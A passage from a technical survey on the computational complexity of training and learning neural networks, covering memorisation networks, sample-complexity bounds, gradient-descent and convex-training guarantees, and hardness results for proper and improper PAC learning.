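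All the weights in its first neuron equal 1, so z − 2 is the sum of the inputs. That sum is ±1 at the positive points on the axes, ±1.1 at the negative ones, and one of −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 at the point of a clause. The output is −0.05 at ±1.1 and at least 0.05 at all the other values. The three units in the second layer allow four changes of sign, so the positive region can consist of three intervals, and the output is positive even at the point of a clause whose entries are all equal.

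Networks with n + 9 or n + 10 parameters still change sign at most twice. The smallest network for these data therefore has n + 8 parameters if the formula has a solution and n + 11 if it does not. For example, a 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes 2,400 examples with 200 inputs each, and the NP-hard question is whether 208 parameters are enough or 211 are needed. This resembles the three-neuron reduction, where a third hidden unit made every dataset easy to fit.

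These distributions are also easy to predict. The network with n + 11 parameters labels every point correctly, and an algorithm can write it down without any training examples. The network does not depend on the clauses, so it makes no errors on clauses absent from the training data.

A few extra parameters hardly affect generalisation. Going from N_D to N_D + 3 parameters only slightly raises the number of examples that the VC bound requires, and even doubling to 2·N_D raises it only about fourfold. An efficient algorithm that always came within a factor of two of N_D would therefore be nearly as useful as an exact one, and this reduction does not rule it out.

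### Whether any efficient method can match N_D²

Yu and colleagues conjecture a much broader barrier. They propose that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient memorisation algorithm can generalise from about N_D² examples on every distribution whose opposite labels are a distance c apart, however large the network it returns. Their own polynomial-time construction does not contradict the conjecture, because the sample size it needs depends on S_D, the number of balls that cover the distribution, rather than on N_D.

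Requiring the network to memorise its data adds almost nothing to the conjecture. Suppose that an efficient learner returns a network of polynomial size that predicts well but mislabels some training examples. For each mislabelled example, we can add a bump like those in the grid construction, centred on the example, with a radius below c and enough height to correct the output there. Every point that D can produce within that radius has the same label as the example, so the bump moves the network's output at those points in the right direction. The corrected network memorises the sample and predicts at least as well as before. So the conjecture is in effect about every efficient method that returns a network, whether or not the network memorises its data.

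That makes it much harder to prove than the theorem. A proof would need distributions with a small N_D on which no polynomial-time method can predict well from only about N_D² examples. Distributions like those above would not work, because a fixed network predicts perfectly on them. N_D must be small because "polynomial time" includes the time needed to read the sample. If N_D is exponential in n, as in the example with the cube's corners, an algorithm that reads N_D² examples already has time exponential in n.

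The conjecture still appears to be open. Lee's theorem on networks with two hidden layers is the nearest later result, but it involves no sample or prediction. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) cites the sample-size results for feedforward networks, then examines what transformers, the networks behind language models, can memorise when their parameters have fixed precision. That question concerns which networks exist, not how long it takes to find them.

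## When can a generalising network be built in polynomial time?

A polynomial-time algorithm can build a network that predicts well if the training sample is dense enough that almost every new point lies close to a training example of its own class. Yu and colleagues prove this by constructing such a network without trying to keep it small. Gradient descent on very wide networks and a convex form of the training problem also have polynomial-time guarantees, but for other kinds of data.

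### The nearest-neighbour rule as a network

The construction compares every training point with every training point of the other class:

1. For two points x_i and x_j with opposite labels, take the hyperplane halfway between them and shift it towards x_i by 1% of their distance. The expression S_ij(x) = (x_i − x_j)·(x − 0.51x_i − 0.49x_j) is positive on x_i's side of the shifted hyperplane and negative on the other side.
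2. In the first layer, compute ReLU(−S_ij(x)) for every such pair, in both orders. This is zero on x_i's side and grows with the distance beyond the hyperplane.
3. In the second layer, give each training point one unit, v_i. It subtracts from r the sum of ReLU(−S_ij(x)) over all points x_j of the other class, and outputs the result if it is positive. Here r is 1% of the smallest squared distance between training points with opposite labels.
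4. Add up the v_i of the positive examples and subtract those of the negative ones.

Let C_i be the region on x_i's side of all its shifted hyperplanes. Inside C_i, the unit v_i equals r. If d is the distance between x_i and x_j, then S_ij(x) + S_ji(x) = −0.02d² for every x. So inside C_i, ReLU(−S_ji(x)) is at least 0.02d², which is at least 2r, and therefore v_j is zero. Only units of x_i's own class are positive there, so the output has the right sign. Every training point lies in its own region, so the network memorises the data.

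For example, take n = 1, with positive examples at 0 and 3 and a negative one at 1. The smallest distance between opposite labels is 1, so r = 0.01, and the network is

v₀ = ReLU(0.01 − ReLU(x − 0.49))

v₁ = ReLU(0.01 − ReLU(0.51 − x) − ReLU(2x − 3.96))

v₃ = ReLU(0.01 − ReLU(4.04 − 2x))

output = v₀ − v₁ + v₃

The output is 0.01 up to x = 0.49, changes sign at 0.5, and is −0.01 between 0.51 and 1.98. It is exactly zero between 1.985 and 2.015, and 0.01 again from 2.02 onwards.

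The nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new point the label of the closest training example, also switches labels at 0.5 and 2. The two match because −S_ij(x) equals 0.01d², which is at least r, on the true halfway hyperplane between x_i and x_j. The unit v_i therefore switches off before x gets closer to any example of the other class than to x_i. So wherever the output is not zero, its sign is the label of the nearest training example. On the four corners of the square from the first section, the network and the rule are both right on about 75% of new points.

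If the sample has N₊ positive and N₋ negative examples, the first layer has 2N₊N₋ units, at most N²/2, each with n weights and a bias. This gives the O(N²n) parameters that Yu and colleagues state. Their count leaves out the second layer's zero weights, which arise because each unit there uses only its own point's comparisons. Including them adds at most N³/2 parameters, which matters when N is larger than n. An algorithm can write down all the weights directly from the data, without search.

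### How many examples are enough

The VC bound gives no guarantee for a network with far more parameters than examples, so the proof of generalisation relies on the geometry of the data. For a point x that D can produce, let L(x) be the distance to the nearest point with the opposite label that D can produce. The *efficient memorisation sample complexity* S_D is the smallest number of balls, each centred at such a point x with radius L(x)/3.1, that cover every point D can produce.

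Suppose a training example x_i falls into a ball with centre v and radius ρ = L(v)/3.1. Any new point x in the same ball is at most 2ρ from x_i. Every training example of the other class is at least 3.1ρ from v, so it is at least 2.1ρ from x. The nearest training example to x therefore has the right label, and the gap between 2ρ and 2.1ρ is just large enough to put x inside C_i despite the shift. So one training example in the ball is enough to classify the whole ball correctly. Any divisor above 3 would work in place of 3.1, with a small enough shift.

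The network can then be wrong only on balls that contain no training example. Balls with probability below ε/S_D add up to less than ε, so we can ignore them. The sample misses any given one of the others with probability at most (1 − ε/S_D)^N, which is at most e^(−εN/S_D). There are at most S_D of these, so the chance of missing even one is at most S_D·e^(−εN/S_D). This is at most δ once

N ≥ S_D · ln(S_D/δ)/ε

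With S_D = 100, an error rate of 5% and a 1% risk of failure, this is about 18,400 examples.

Yu and colleagues prove that S_D is at most ([6.2n/c] + 1)ⁿ when points with opposite labels are at least c apart, where the square brackets mean rounding down. The proof lays a fine grid over the unit cube and keeps one data point near each grid point. For c = 0.5, the bound is 625 when n = 2 and about 10²¹ when n = 10. Using the diagonal of each grid cell more carefully lowers the bound for n = 10 to 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, which is still far too many points.

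### Too little data or too little computing time

S_D can be exponentially large for different reasons, and one is a lack of data rather than computing time. Suppose D picks one of the 2ⁿ corners of the unit cube at random, with arbitrary labels. As with the m random points in the previous section, a method that works for every labelling needs examples from a large share of the corners. When n = 30, a million examples cover fewer than 0.1% of them. Yu and colleagues conclude that some distributions require a number of examples exponential in n, which makes S_D exponential too.

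If the inputs are still the corners but the label is the first coordinate, the nearest corner with the opposite label is at distance 1, so each ball has radius 0.32 and contains a single corner. S_D is again 2ⁿ, although one threshold unit labels everything correctly and linear programming finds such a unit from roughly n/ε examples. The nearest-neighbour rule does poorly because the other coordinates dominate the distance. With n = 100 and 10,000 examples, the nearest example typically differs from a new point in about 31 coordinates, so the rule is right only about 69% of the time. There is enough data and computing time to learn this label, but the construction uses the data badly.

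Computing time would be the obstacle if a sample contained enough information to predict well but no polynomial-time method could extract it. The conjecture in the previous section is that this happens for some distributions when N is about N_D². The nearest-neighbour construction always runs in time polynomial in N, but it can need too much data.

### Results on digits and photographs

Yu and colleagues tested the construction on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. For every pair of digits, they built a network from 500 images of each digit. This gives a first layer with 500,000 units and about 390 million weights and biases. Accuracy on test images ranged from 91% to 99%.

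They also compared it, on five pairs of similar digits, with two of the smaller memorising networks described earlier, one by Park and colleagues and one by Vardi and colleagues. Both networks first project the image onto a line.

| Digits | Nearest-neighbour construction | Park and colleagues | Vardi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | 98% | 51% | 46% |
| 2 and 3 | 96% | 50% | 51% |
| 4 and 9 | 91% | 45% | 46% |
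| 5 and 6 | 96% | 59% | 47% |
| 8 and 9 | 96% | 41% | 48% |

Guessing would give about 50%. All three networks fit their training data perfectly, so the comparison shows that, in practice, a network with a perfect fit can still predict poorly.

The construction did much worse on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. With 3,000 images per class, its accuracy averaged 74% over the 45 pairs of classes, ranging from 54% on cats and dogs to 87% on cars and horses. The first layer for each pair has 18 million units and about 55 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues also used gradient descent to train ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11 million parameters, on the same images. They report 96% accuracy for cats and dogs and 97% to 99% for every other pair. They do not say whether they measured these figures on test images, and 96% test accuracy on cats and dogs would be unusually high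 after 20 passes through 6,000 images, so the true gap may be smaller. They still conclude that their algorithm cannot match ordinary training and is mainly of theoretical interest.

### Gradient descent on very wide networks

Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that most reduces the training loss. In a small network it can stop at a poor solution, as the single ReLU with two examples showed. If the network is wide enough, fitting the data requires only tiny changes to each weight, and over such small changes the output is almost a linear function of the weights. Training then resembles fitting a linear model, which has no bad local optima when the loss is convex. The linear model's inputs are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to each weight at the random start. These derivatives define a measure of similarity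 between examples called the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK).

The strongest recent guarantee of this kind for deep ReLU classifiers comes from Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*. They assume that the data have a margin γ in the linear model. This means that some change to the starting weights, of total length 1, would raise the linearised output by at least γ on every positive example and lower it by at least γ on every negative one. For a network with L hidden layers, about L·N steps of gradient descent then bring the average loss on new data, over the course of training, down to about

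L⁶/(γ²N)

ignoring logarithmic factors. Earlier bounds for deep networks either fell only as 1/√N or assumed smooth units and grew exponentially with L.

Li and colleagues illustrate the result with a noisy version of XOR. In each point, exactly one of the first two coordinates is non-zero, and the label depends only on which one it is. The other n − 2 coordinates are random signs. Since 1/γ is of order n, the bound on the loss is of order n²/N. In their experiments the test error was close to 0.15n²/N. S_D for this distribution is 2ⁿ, because every ball contains a single point. For n = 20, the bound based on S_D therefore requires about two billion examples to reach 1% error with 99% confidence. If the measured pattern continues, the error would reach 1% at N = 6,000.

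The theorem requires about N³·L¹⁶·n/γ⁸ units per layer, again without logarithmic factors. For n = 6, N = 64 and one hidden layer, and taking γ as 1/n, that is more than two trillion units, while the network in the experiments had 128. The required width is still polynomial, but it is far larger than the method needs. The requirements are milder for networks with a single hidden layer. *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) reduced the dependence on N to a power of its logarithm, though the factor 1/γ⁸ remains. *Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) improved the error bound for such networks from 1/√N to 1/N, with the same dependence on γ.

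*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that deep ReLU networks that predict numbers instead of labels reach the best possible rate for targets of a given smoothness relative to the NTK. In one typical case the excess error falls as N^(−2/3). The width they need is polynomial in L, N and n. Kernel regression, a classical method that uses no network, reaches the same rate and also runs in polynomial time. The proof shows that the trained network stays close to the kernel method, so it cannot show that the network does better.

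Learning arbitrary labels on the cube's corners also remains exponentially hard under the margin assumption. Every method needs on the order of 2ⁿ examples, so for some labellings γ must be exponentially small in n, and the required width is then exponential too.

Some newer results do not need the linear approximation. Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, covers many architectures, including transformers of sufficient width. From almost every starting point, gradient descent approaches a point where the gradient is zero, and outside a negligible set of weights every such point is a global minimum of the training loss. Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025), in *Convergence of the Gradient Flow for Shallow ReLU Networks*, study an idealised training process with infinitely small steps. They need only about log N hidden units, provided that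 the inputs are high-dimensional and only weakly correlated. Both results guarantee a good fit to the training data, but not good predictions on new data.

### Training as a convex program

Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, showed how to find the best weights for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs by solving a single convex problem. The training objective must include weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and the network must be wide enough. N + 1 hidden units always suffice. The method has three steps:

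1. List every activation pattern, meaning every set of examples on which a single ReLU unit can be active.
2. For each pattern, introduce two unknown weight vectors, one for a unit that adds to the output and one for a unit that subtracts from it. Linear inequalities force each vector to produce its pattern, so the network's output on every example is a linear function of the unknowns.
3. Minimise the training loss plus a penalty on the lengths of the vectors.

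The penalty is on the vectors' lengths, not their squared lengths, because we can shift scale between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights without changing its output. The split that minimises the sum of squares makes that sum proportional to the product of the sizes of the incoming and outgoing weights. This penalty tends to set most vectors to exactly zero, and the remaining ones become the hidden units.

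The algorithm of Arora and colleagues, described earlier, also goes through activation patterns, but it tries every combination of patterns for k units. Here the width is not fixed in advance, so all patterns can enter one problem together, and the running time no longer contains their number to the power k.

For 1,000 examples in general position and units without biases, the list of patterns has 2,000 entries when n = 2 and about 10⁴⁰ when n = 20. The list grows as a power of the number of examples, and the exponent depends on the rank of the data, the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary. So the method takes polynomial time when the rank is fixed, but not in general. *Polynomial-Time Solutions for ReLU Network Training* (Wang and Pilanci, 2023) proves that for some datasets it is NP-hard even to get within about 0.6% of the best objective value. It also shows that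 the exact solution takes polynomial time when inputs with the same label are less than 90 degrees apart and inputs with opposite labels are at least 90 degrees apart.

In practice, researchers solve the problem over a random sample of patterns. Kim and Pilanci (2024), in *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time*, guarantee an objective value within a logarithmic factor of the best. This guarantee is loose, since ln 1,000 is about 7. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) relies on an earlier result that sampling does not worsen the solution under mild conditions. The 0.6% theorem implies that, unless RP = NP, those conditions cannot hold for every dataset when the number of sampled patterns is polynomial.

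Restricting the weights can make the full list of patterns short enough to use. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) assumes that most weights are zero, so there are far fewer patterns. For instance, if each hidden unit uses only two of 20 inputs, 1,000 examples allow at most 190 × 2,000 = 380,000 patterns instead of 10⁴⁰, and a computer can solve the convex problem exactly. The solution is the network of that sparse form that does best on the training objective. Its accuracy on new data depends on whether a sparse network suits the source of the data.

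## Does NP-hard fitting mean that prediction is hard?

NP-hard fitting makes prediction hard for a learner that must output a network of a prescribed form. A polynomial-time learner of this kind could be used to solve the fitting problem, so none exists unless RP = NP. A learner that may output something else, as the nearest-neighbour construction does, can sometimes predict well in polynomial time even though fitting the prescribed form is NP-hard.

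### From prediction to fitting

The standard model of efficient prediction is *probably approximately correct (PAC) learning*, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The class of possible targets is known, and could be, for example, all functions that a three-neuron threshold network can compute. The target that labels the data and the distribution D of the inputs are unknown. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) defines a PAC learner as an algorithm that draws random labelled examples and, with probability at least 1 − δ, outputs a rule with an error rate of at most ε. The learner must succeed for every target in the class and every D. An efficient learner runs in time polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the target, and its output must be quick to evaluate.

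As before, a proper learner must output a rule from the target class, but an improper learner may output any rule that is quick to evaluate.

Suppose that three-neuron threshold networks had an efficient proper learner. We could then decide whether such a network fits N given examples:

1. Run the learner on random draws from the N examples, each equally likely.
2. Set ε to 1/(N + 1).
3. Stop the learner at its time limit and test its output on all N examples. Answer yes if it labels every one correctly.

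A network that mislabels even one of the N examples has an error rate of at least 1/N, which exceeds the allowed error ε = 1/(N + 1). So if some weights fit the data, the learner finds such weights with probability at least 1 − δ. If no weights fit, no three-neuron network can pass the test, so the answer is never a false yes. The running time stays polynomial because 1/ε is only N + 1.

This puts the fitting problem in RP. Since fitting is NP-complete, an efficient proper learner exists only if RP = NP.

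Conversely, an efficient algorithm that always found fitting weights would be a proper learner, because a three-neuron network has a small VC dimension. DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag (1994) make this point about their networks in *On a Learnability Question Associated to Neural Networks with Continuous Activations*. The VC dimension of those networks grows slowly, so a modest sample contains enough information to predict well, and the obstacle to learning is the time that fitting takes.

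The argument fails at step 3 for improper learners. An improper learner may return a larger network that fits the data whether or not a three-neuron network does, so passing the test no longer shows that a three-neuron network can fit the data.

### A class that is hard to learn only in its own form

Pitt and Valiant (1988), in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, gave the classic case. Their targets are logical formulas in *disjunctive normal form* (DNF), an OR of ANDs. Each AND is called a term, so a three-term DNF is an OR of three ANDs.

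Finding a three-term DNF that fits a dataset is as hard as the NP-complete problem of colouring a graph's vertices with three colours so that no edge joins two of the same colour. The translation turns a graph into a dataset with one input for each vertex. Each vertex gives a positive example with 0 at its own input and 1 everywhere else. Each edge gives a negative example with 0 at the inputs for its two ends and 1 everywhere else.

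Take four vertices with edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4. Colour vertices 1 and 4 red, vertex 2 green and vertex 3 blue. For each colour, write the AND of all the variables whose vertices do *not* have that colour:

(x₂ and x₃) or (x₁ and x₃ and x₄) or (x₁ and x₂ and x₄)

| Point | Comes from | Label | Term that accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0111 | vertex 1 | positive | x₂ and x₃ |
| 1011 | vertex 2 | positive | x₁ and x₃ and x₄ |
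| 1101 | vertex 3 | positive | x₁ and x₂ and x₄ |
| 1110 | vertex 4 | positive | x₂ and x₃ |
| 0011 | edge 1–2 | negative | none |
| 0101 | edge 1–3 | negative | none |
| 1001 | edge 2–3 | negative | none |
| 1100 | edge 3–4 | negative | none |

Conversely, any three-term DNF that fits the data gives a colouring if we colour each vertex by a term that accepts its point. If one term accepted the points of both ends i and j of an edge, it could not contain x_i or x_j, since each is 0 at one of the two points. It could not contain a negated variable either, since every variable is 1 at one or both points. It would therefore accept the point with 0 in both positions i and j, which is a negative example, so the two ends must have different colours.

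By the argument above, three-term DNFs have no efficient proper learner unless RP = NP. However, following an observation by Ravi Boppana, Pitt and Valiant show that an efficient improper learner exists. It outputs a 3-CNF, which is an AND of clauses, each an OR of at most three entries.

Every three-term DNF is equivalent to a 3-CNF. To convert one, pick one entry from each term, join the three by OR, and take the AND of the results for all possible picks. The formula above has terms with two, three and three entries, so there are 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 picks. For example, x₂ from the first term and x₁ from each of the others gives (x₁ or x₂). Many of the 18 clauses are redundant, because they only add an entry to a shorter clause. Five remain:

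(x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or x₃) and (x₂ or x₃) and (x₂ or x₄) and (x₃ or x₄)

There is one clause for each pair of vertices with different colours.

Learning a 3-CNF is easy. The learner starts with the AND of every possible clause of up to three entries and deletes each clause that is false on some positive example. It never deletes a clause of the target, since the target is true on every positive example. The resulting formula therefore rejects everything the target rejects, and it accepts every positive example in the sample.

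With four variables there are 64 clauses. The learner deletes every clause that one of the four positive examples violates, which leaves 22. Together these require that at most one of the four inputs is 0. This rule fits all eight examples, but no three-term DNF can compute it. The rule also rejects the points for the missing edges 1–4 and 2–4, so a three-term DNF for it would give a three-colouring of four vertices that are all joined to one another, which is impossible. The learner avoids the colouring problem because its output need not correspond to a colouring.

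Proper learning can become easier when the class grows. Three-term DNFs have no efficient proper learner unless RP = NP, but 3-CNFs, which can express every three-term DNF and more, do have one.

Pitt and Valiant found a similar contrast for a single threshold unit. If every weight must be 0 or 1, the unit has no efficient proper learner unless RP = NP, but a learner that may use any weights can find a good unit by linear programming. They also point out that their hardness proofs use particular distributions, so learning may still be easy on natural distributions.

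Blum and Rivest's XOR network is another example, since a single threshold unit that receives products of pairs of inputs can replace it. For n = 100, including squares, that unit has 5,150 inputs and a VC dimension of 5,151, so it also predicts well from a sample several times larger than 5,151/ε. Blum and Rivest concluded that it is important to find a suitable network and input encoding for each training problem.

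### Short rules and Occam's razor

A richer output can also memorise the data without predicting anything. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth found a condition that excludes this in 1987, in a theorem named after Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. Fix a finite set H of rules before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H that fits N random examples has an error rate of at most ε, provided that

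N ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε

The proof is a union bound over the rules with an error rate above ε. Each of these labels a random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, and all N with probability below (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). There are at most |H| such rules, so the probability that any of them fits all N examples is at most |H|·e^(−εN), which is at most δ.

If we can write each rule in H in b bits, H has at most 2^b members and ln|H| is at most about 0.69b. With 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, a 1,000-bit rule that fits has an error rate of at most 7%. For a 10,000-bit rule the bound is 69%, which is useless, and such a rule is long enough to list all the labels. The bound therefore guarantees good prediction only if the rule is much shorter than that list.

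This is also why networks with √N parameters can memorise and still fail on new data. They have few weights, but each weight takes up so many bits that the total is at least N.

Switching from DNF to CNF saves computing time but requires far more data. For n = 100, there are at most 3³⁰⁰ three-term DNFs, so by the formula about 6,700 examples are enough for 5% error with 99% confidence, given unlimited computing time. There are 1,313,600 possible clauses for a 3-CNF, and the same guarantee takes about 18 million examples. The improper learner's running time for k-term DNFs grows like n raised to a multiple of k, and Servedio reports that nobody has found a better algorithm for constant k since 1984.

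A rule can predict well without being the shortest one that fits the examples. If the shortest has 100 bits, an algorithm that always found it would need about 1,500 examples for 5% error. Another algorithm might return rules of up to 100·√N bits, where N is the number of examples. With about 1.9 million examples, its rule can be nearly 1,400 times longer than the shortest and still have an error rate of at most 5%.

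The same holds for the smallest memorising network. By the VC bound, an algorithm that returned a network with up to N_D·N^(1/4) parameters would still generalise from roughly (N_D²/ε)² examples. Finding the exact minimum would therefore matter only for a method that had to succeed with about N_D² examples, which is the case Yu and colleagues' conjecture covers.

Compression is also necessary, in the sense that any efficient learner can be used to compress the labels of a large sample. Suppose an efficient learner reaches at least 75% accuracy on every distribution. *Boosting*, which Robert Schapire introduced in 1990, runs this learner repeatedly on the N examples, each time giving more weight to those that earlier rules mislabelled. After T rounds, a majority vote of the rules mislabels at most a fraction e^(−T/8) of the examples. Once T exceeds 8·ln N, that fraction is below 1/N, so the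 vote labels every example correctly. For a million examples, 111 rules are enough, and the size of each rule does not depend on N.

But a majority vote of DNFs is not a DNF, so this does not show that a proper learner can compress the data into a rule of the form it learns. Board and Pitt proved in 1990 that it can if a list of exceptions can be added to a rule without changing its form or making it much larger. Their algorithm runs the learner with a moderate ε, then lists as exceptions the training examples that the rule mislabels. Setting ε = 1/√N leaves about √N exceptions, or 1,000 for a million examples. If the size of the rule grows in proportion to 1/ε, the rule and its exceptions together grow much more slowly than N.

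Networks of unlimited size can fit exceptions by adding bumps, as described in the section on the smallest memorising network. Exceptions are harder to handle in DNFs, because one extra term can add a point, but removing a point can turn every term into n terms. Alekhnovich, Braverman and colleagues (2007) note in *The Complexity of Properly Learning Simple Concept Classes* that nobody knows whether an efficient proper learner for DNFs, or for intersections of half-spaces, would yield such a compression algorithm.

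### How much richer must the output be?

Letting a learner output a formula with more terms than the target often does not make learning efficient. Pitt and Valiant proved that, for k ≥ 4, no efficient learner for k-term DNFs can output DNFs with 2k − 3 terms unless RP = NP. Alekhnovich and colleagues extended this by showing that even two-term DNFs have no efficient learner that outputs k-term DNFs, for any constant k.

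They proved a similar theorem for intersections of two half-spaces, the problem underlying the three-neuron network. If an efficient algorithm can learn every such intersection, on every distribution, by outputting an intersection of k half-spaces for some constant k, then RP = NP.

The proof reuses Blum and Rivest's data. If an intersection of k half-spaces fits those data, we can colour each element by the first half-space that excludes its negative point. No set then has only one colour, for the same reason as in the three-neuron proof. Dinur, Regev and Smyth had proved that finding such a colouring with k colours is NP-hard for any constant k, even when every set has three elements and two colours are enough.

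This theorem requires the output to be an AND. An OR of two half-spaces can always be fitted to the same data without any search, and Blum and Rivest needed their six extra examples to rule out that solution.

*On Hardness of Learning Intersection of Two Halfspaces* (Khot and Saket, 2008) closed this gap for every way of combining the half-spaces, using different data. Suppose some intersection of two half-spaces labels a set of points perfectly. For any fixed ℓ and ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a function of up to ℓ half-spaces that labels a fraction 1/2 + ε of those points correctly, unless RP = NP. Under the same assumption, for example, no efficient algorithm can always find a network with 1,000 hidden threshold units that labels even 51% of the points correctly, whatever comes after the hidden layer.

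Khot and Saket's data come in pairs of extremely close points, one positive and one negative. A rule with accuracy 1/2 + ε must classify both points correctly in at least a fraction 2ε of the pairs. Some half-space must separate the two points in each of those pairs, so at least one of the ℓ half-spaces separates at least a fraction 2ε/ℓ of all pairs. Khot and Saket arranged the points so that the weights of such a half-space would give a good solution to an NP-hard constraint problem.

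Even these data are easy to fit if the learner may output a different kind of rule. When a perfect solution exists, its two half-spaces have parallel boundaries, and the positive points are those with (r·x)² ≤ c² for some vector r and number c. Khot and Saket point out that linear programming can therefore find a quadratic rule that fits, which is again a single threshold unit applied to products of inputs.

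As Servedio reports, Ghoshal and Saket proved in 2021 that two-term DNFs are also hard to learn with any function of a constant number of half-spaces. But the deletion algorithm learns them as 2-CNFs, and each clause of a 2-CNF is a half-space when the inputs are 0 or 1. There are 2n² possible clauses, or 20,000 for n = 100. A network with one hidden threshold unit for each clause and an AND at the output can therefore learn two-term DNFs in polynomial time, which is impossible with a constant number of hidden units unless RP = NP. The network's hidden weights are the same for every dataset, and training only removes units.

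Allowing a polynomial number of units does not always make efficient learning possible, however. Alekhnovich and colleagues proved that, unless RP = NP, no efficient learner for DNFs with any number of terms can output an OR of half-spaces, even if the number of half-spaces can be any polynomial in n, 1/ε and the size of the target. An OR of half-spaces is a network with one hidden layer of threshold units and an OR as its output unit.

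The argument with ε = 1/(N + 1) does not prove this, because with that ε a learner has time to output one term for each positive example, and such a DNF always fits. Alekhnovich and colleagues start from a graph and build a dataset with more points than the learner has time to read. If the graph needs few colours, some DNF with at most n terms fits every label. If it needs almost as many colours as it has vertices, every OR of half-spaces with a small error rate has more half-spaces than the learner has time to write down. Telling these two kinds of graph apart is NP-hard under randomised reductions.

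Neither this theorem nor Khot and Saket's covers the networks closest to those used in practice, which have polynomially many hidden units and an output unit with adjustable weights.

### Two half-spaces with no restriction on the output

Tiegel (2026) points out in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* that nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can learn intersections of two half-spaces when the learner may output any hypothesis. The quadratic trick does not work in general, because some intersections of two half-spaces need polynomials whose degree grows in proportion to n, as Alexander Sherstov proved.

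The difficulty is *credit assignment*. A negative example lies outside at least one of the half-spaces, but its label does not identify which. Examples that include intermediate results can remove this kind of difficulty. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) discusses a threshold unit applied repeatedly to its own output. Under cryptographic assumptions, it is hard to learn to predict the final answer from examples that contain only inputs and answers. If each example also includes every intermediate output, fitting the unit becomes easy, and so does learning.

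Without such help, the fastest known algorithm comes from Alman, Patel and Servedio (2026), in *Learning Functions of Halfspaces*. It guesses its way around credit assignment:

1. Draw a random direction. With a small probability, it leans noticeably towards the direction of the first half-space.
2. Keep only the examples that lie far out along this direction, or far out the opposite way. If the guess was good, almost all of them lie on the same side of the first half-space.
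3. If they lie outside it, nearly all of them are negative. If they lie inside it, their labels depend almost entirely on the second half-space, and linear programming can find that one.
4. Use the resulting rule in this region and the more common label everywhere else. This is right slightly more than half the time, and boosting turns many such rules into an accurate one.

A guess is good with probability about 2^(−√n), with extra powers of log n in the exponent, and the running time is the inverse of that probability. This is the first algorithm for the problem whose exponent grows more slowly than n. The logarithms matter in practice. If the extra factor were (log₂ n)², the exponent would fall below n only for n above 65,536.

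If every example is also at least a distance γ from the boundaries, the best known algorithms that work for every distribution take time n^O(log 1/γ), according to *Learning Intersections of Two Margin Halfspaces* (2025). This is only slightly more than polynomial, but it is still unknown whether polynomial time is possible, even with this margin.

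## Can P ≠ NP alone rule out every efficient learner?

Nobody has proved that it can. The NP-hardness results for prediction in the previous section all restrict the form of the learner's output. To rule out every efficient learner, researchers have had to assume more than P ≠ NP, usually that some encryption scheme is secure. A 2025 result assumes only RP ≠ NP, but it covers only learners that see very few examples.

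If P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could find the smallest circuit that fits a sample, and by the Occam bound that circuit would predict well. So a proof that some efficiently computable functions are hard to learn would also prove that P ≠ NP. It is not known whether P ≠ NP implies that such functions exist.

### Why a list of examples is not enough

Most of the reductions in the earlier sections turn a formula or a collection of sets into a list of N labelled points. Such reductions cannot work against an improper learner, which can store the list in a table, or in a network with one bump per positive example, and so label every point correctly whether or not the formula has a solution.

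A reduction would have to produce a *sampler* instead, an efficient procedure that turns random bits r into a point X(r) and a label Y(r) and covers far more points than a table could list. If the formula has a solution, some small circuit must compute the label from the point. If it has none, every efficient rule must predict the labels poorly. We could then decide whether the formula has a solution by running the learner on the sampler's output and testing its rule on fresh draws.

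The problem is in the first case. Suppose that, given a point x, we can find random bits r′ with X(r′) = x. Running the sampler on r′ then gives Y(r′), which is the correct label because the label depends only on x. This predicts the label without a learner, so the reduction would also decide the formula without one. A useful sampler must therefore be easy to run and hard to reverse. Cryptographers call such a function a *one-way function*. It has to be hard to reverse on random inputs, whereas NP-hardness concerns only the worst input.

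In 2008 Applebaum, Barak and Xiao, in *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions*, developed this observation into two theorems about reductions from an NP-complete problem to learning small circuits:

- If the reduction produces one sampler and answers yes exactly when the labels are predictable, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level. The same follows if it produces many samplers at once and uses the learner's rules only by evaluating them.
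- If the reduction consults the learner in a constant number of rounds, and may also inspect the code of its rules, then any problem in NP that is hard on average yields a one-way function.

Most researchers believe that the hierarchy does not collapse. The second consequence may well be true, but proving it would be a major breakthrough in cryptography. Nobody has yet ruled out Pessiland, Russell Impagliazzo's name for a world in which typical instances of some NP problem are hard but one-way functions do not exist.

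The second theorem follows from the reversal argument. If one-way functions do not exist, an algorithm can reverse the sampler, but only for typical formulas. The reduction then solves typical formulas without a learner, so the NP problem is not hard on average.

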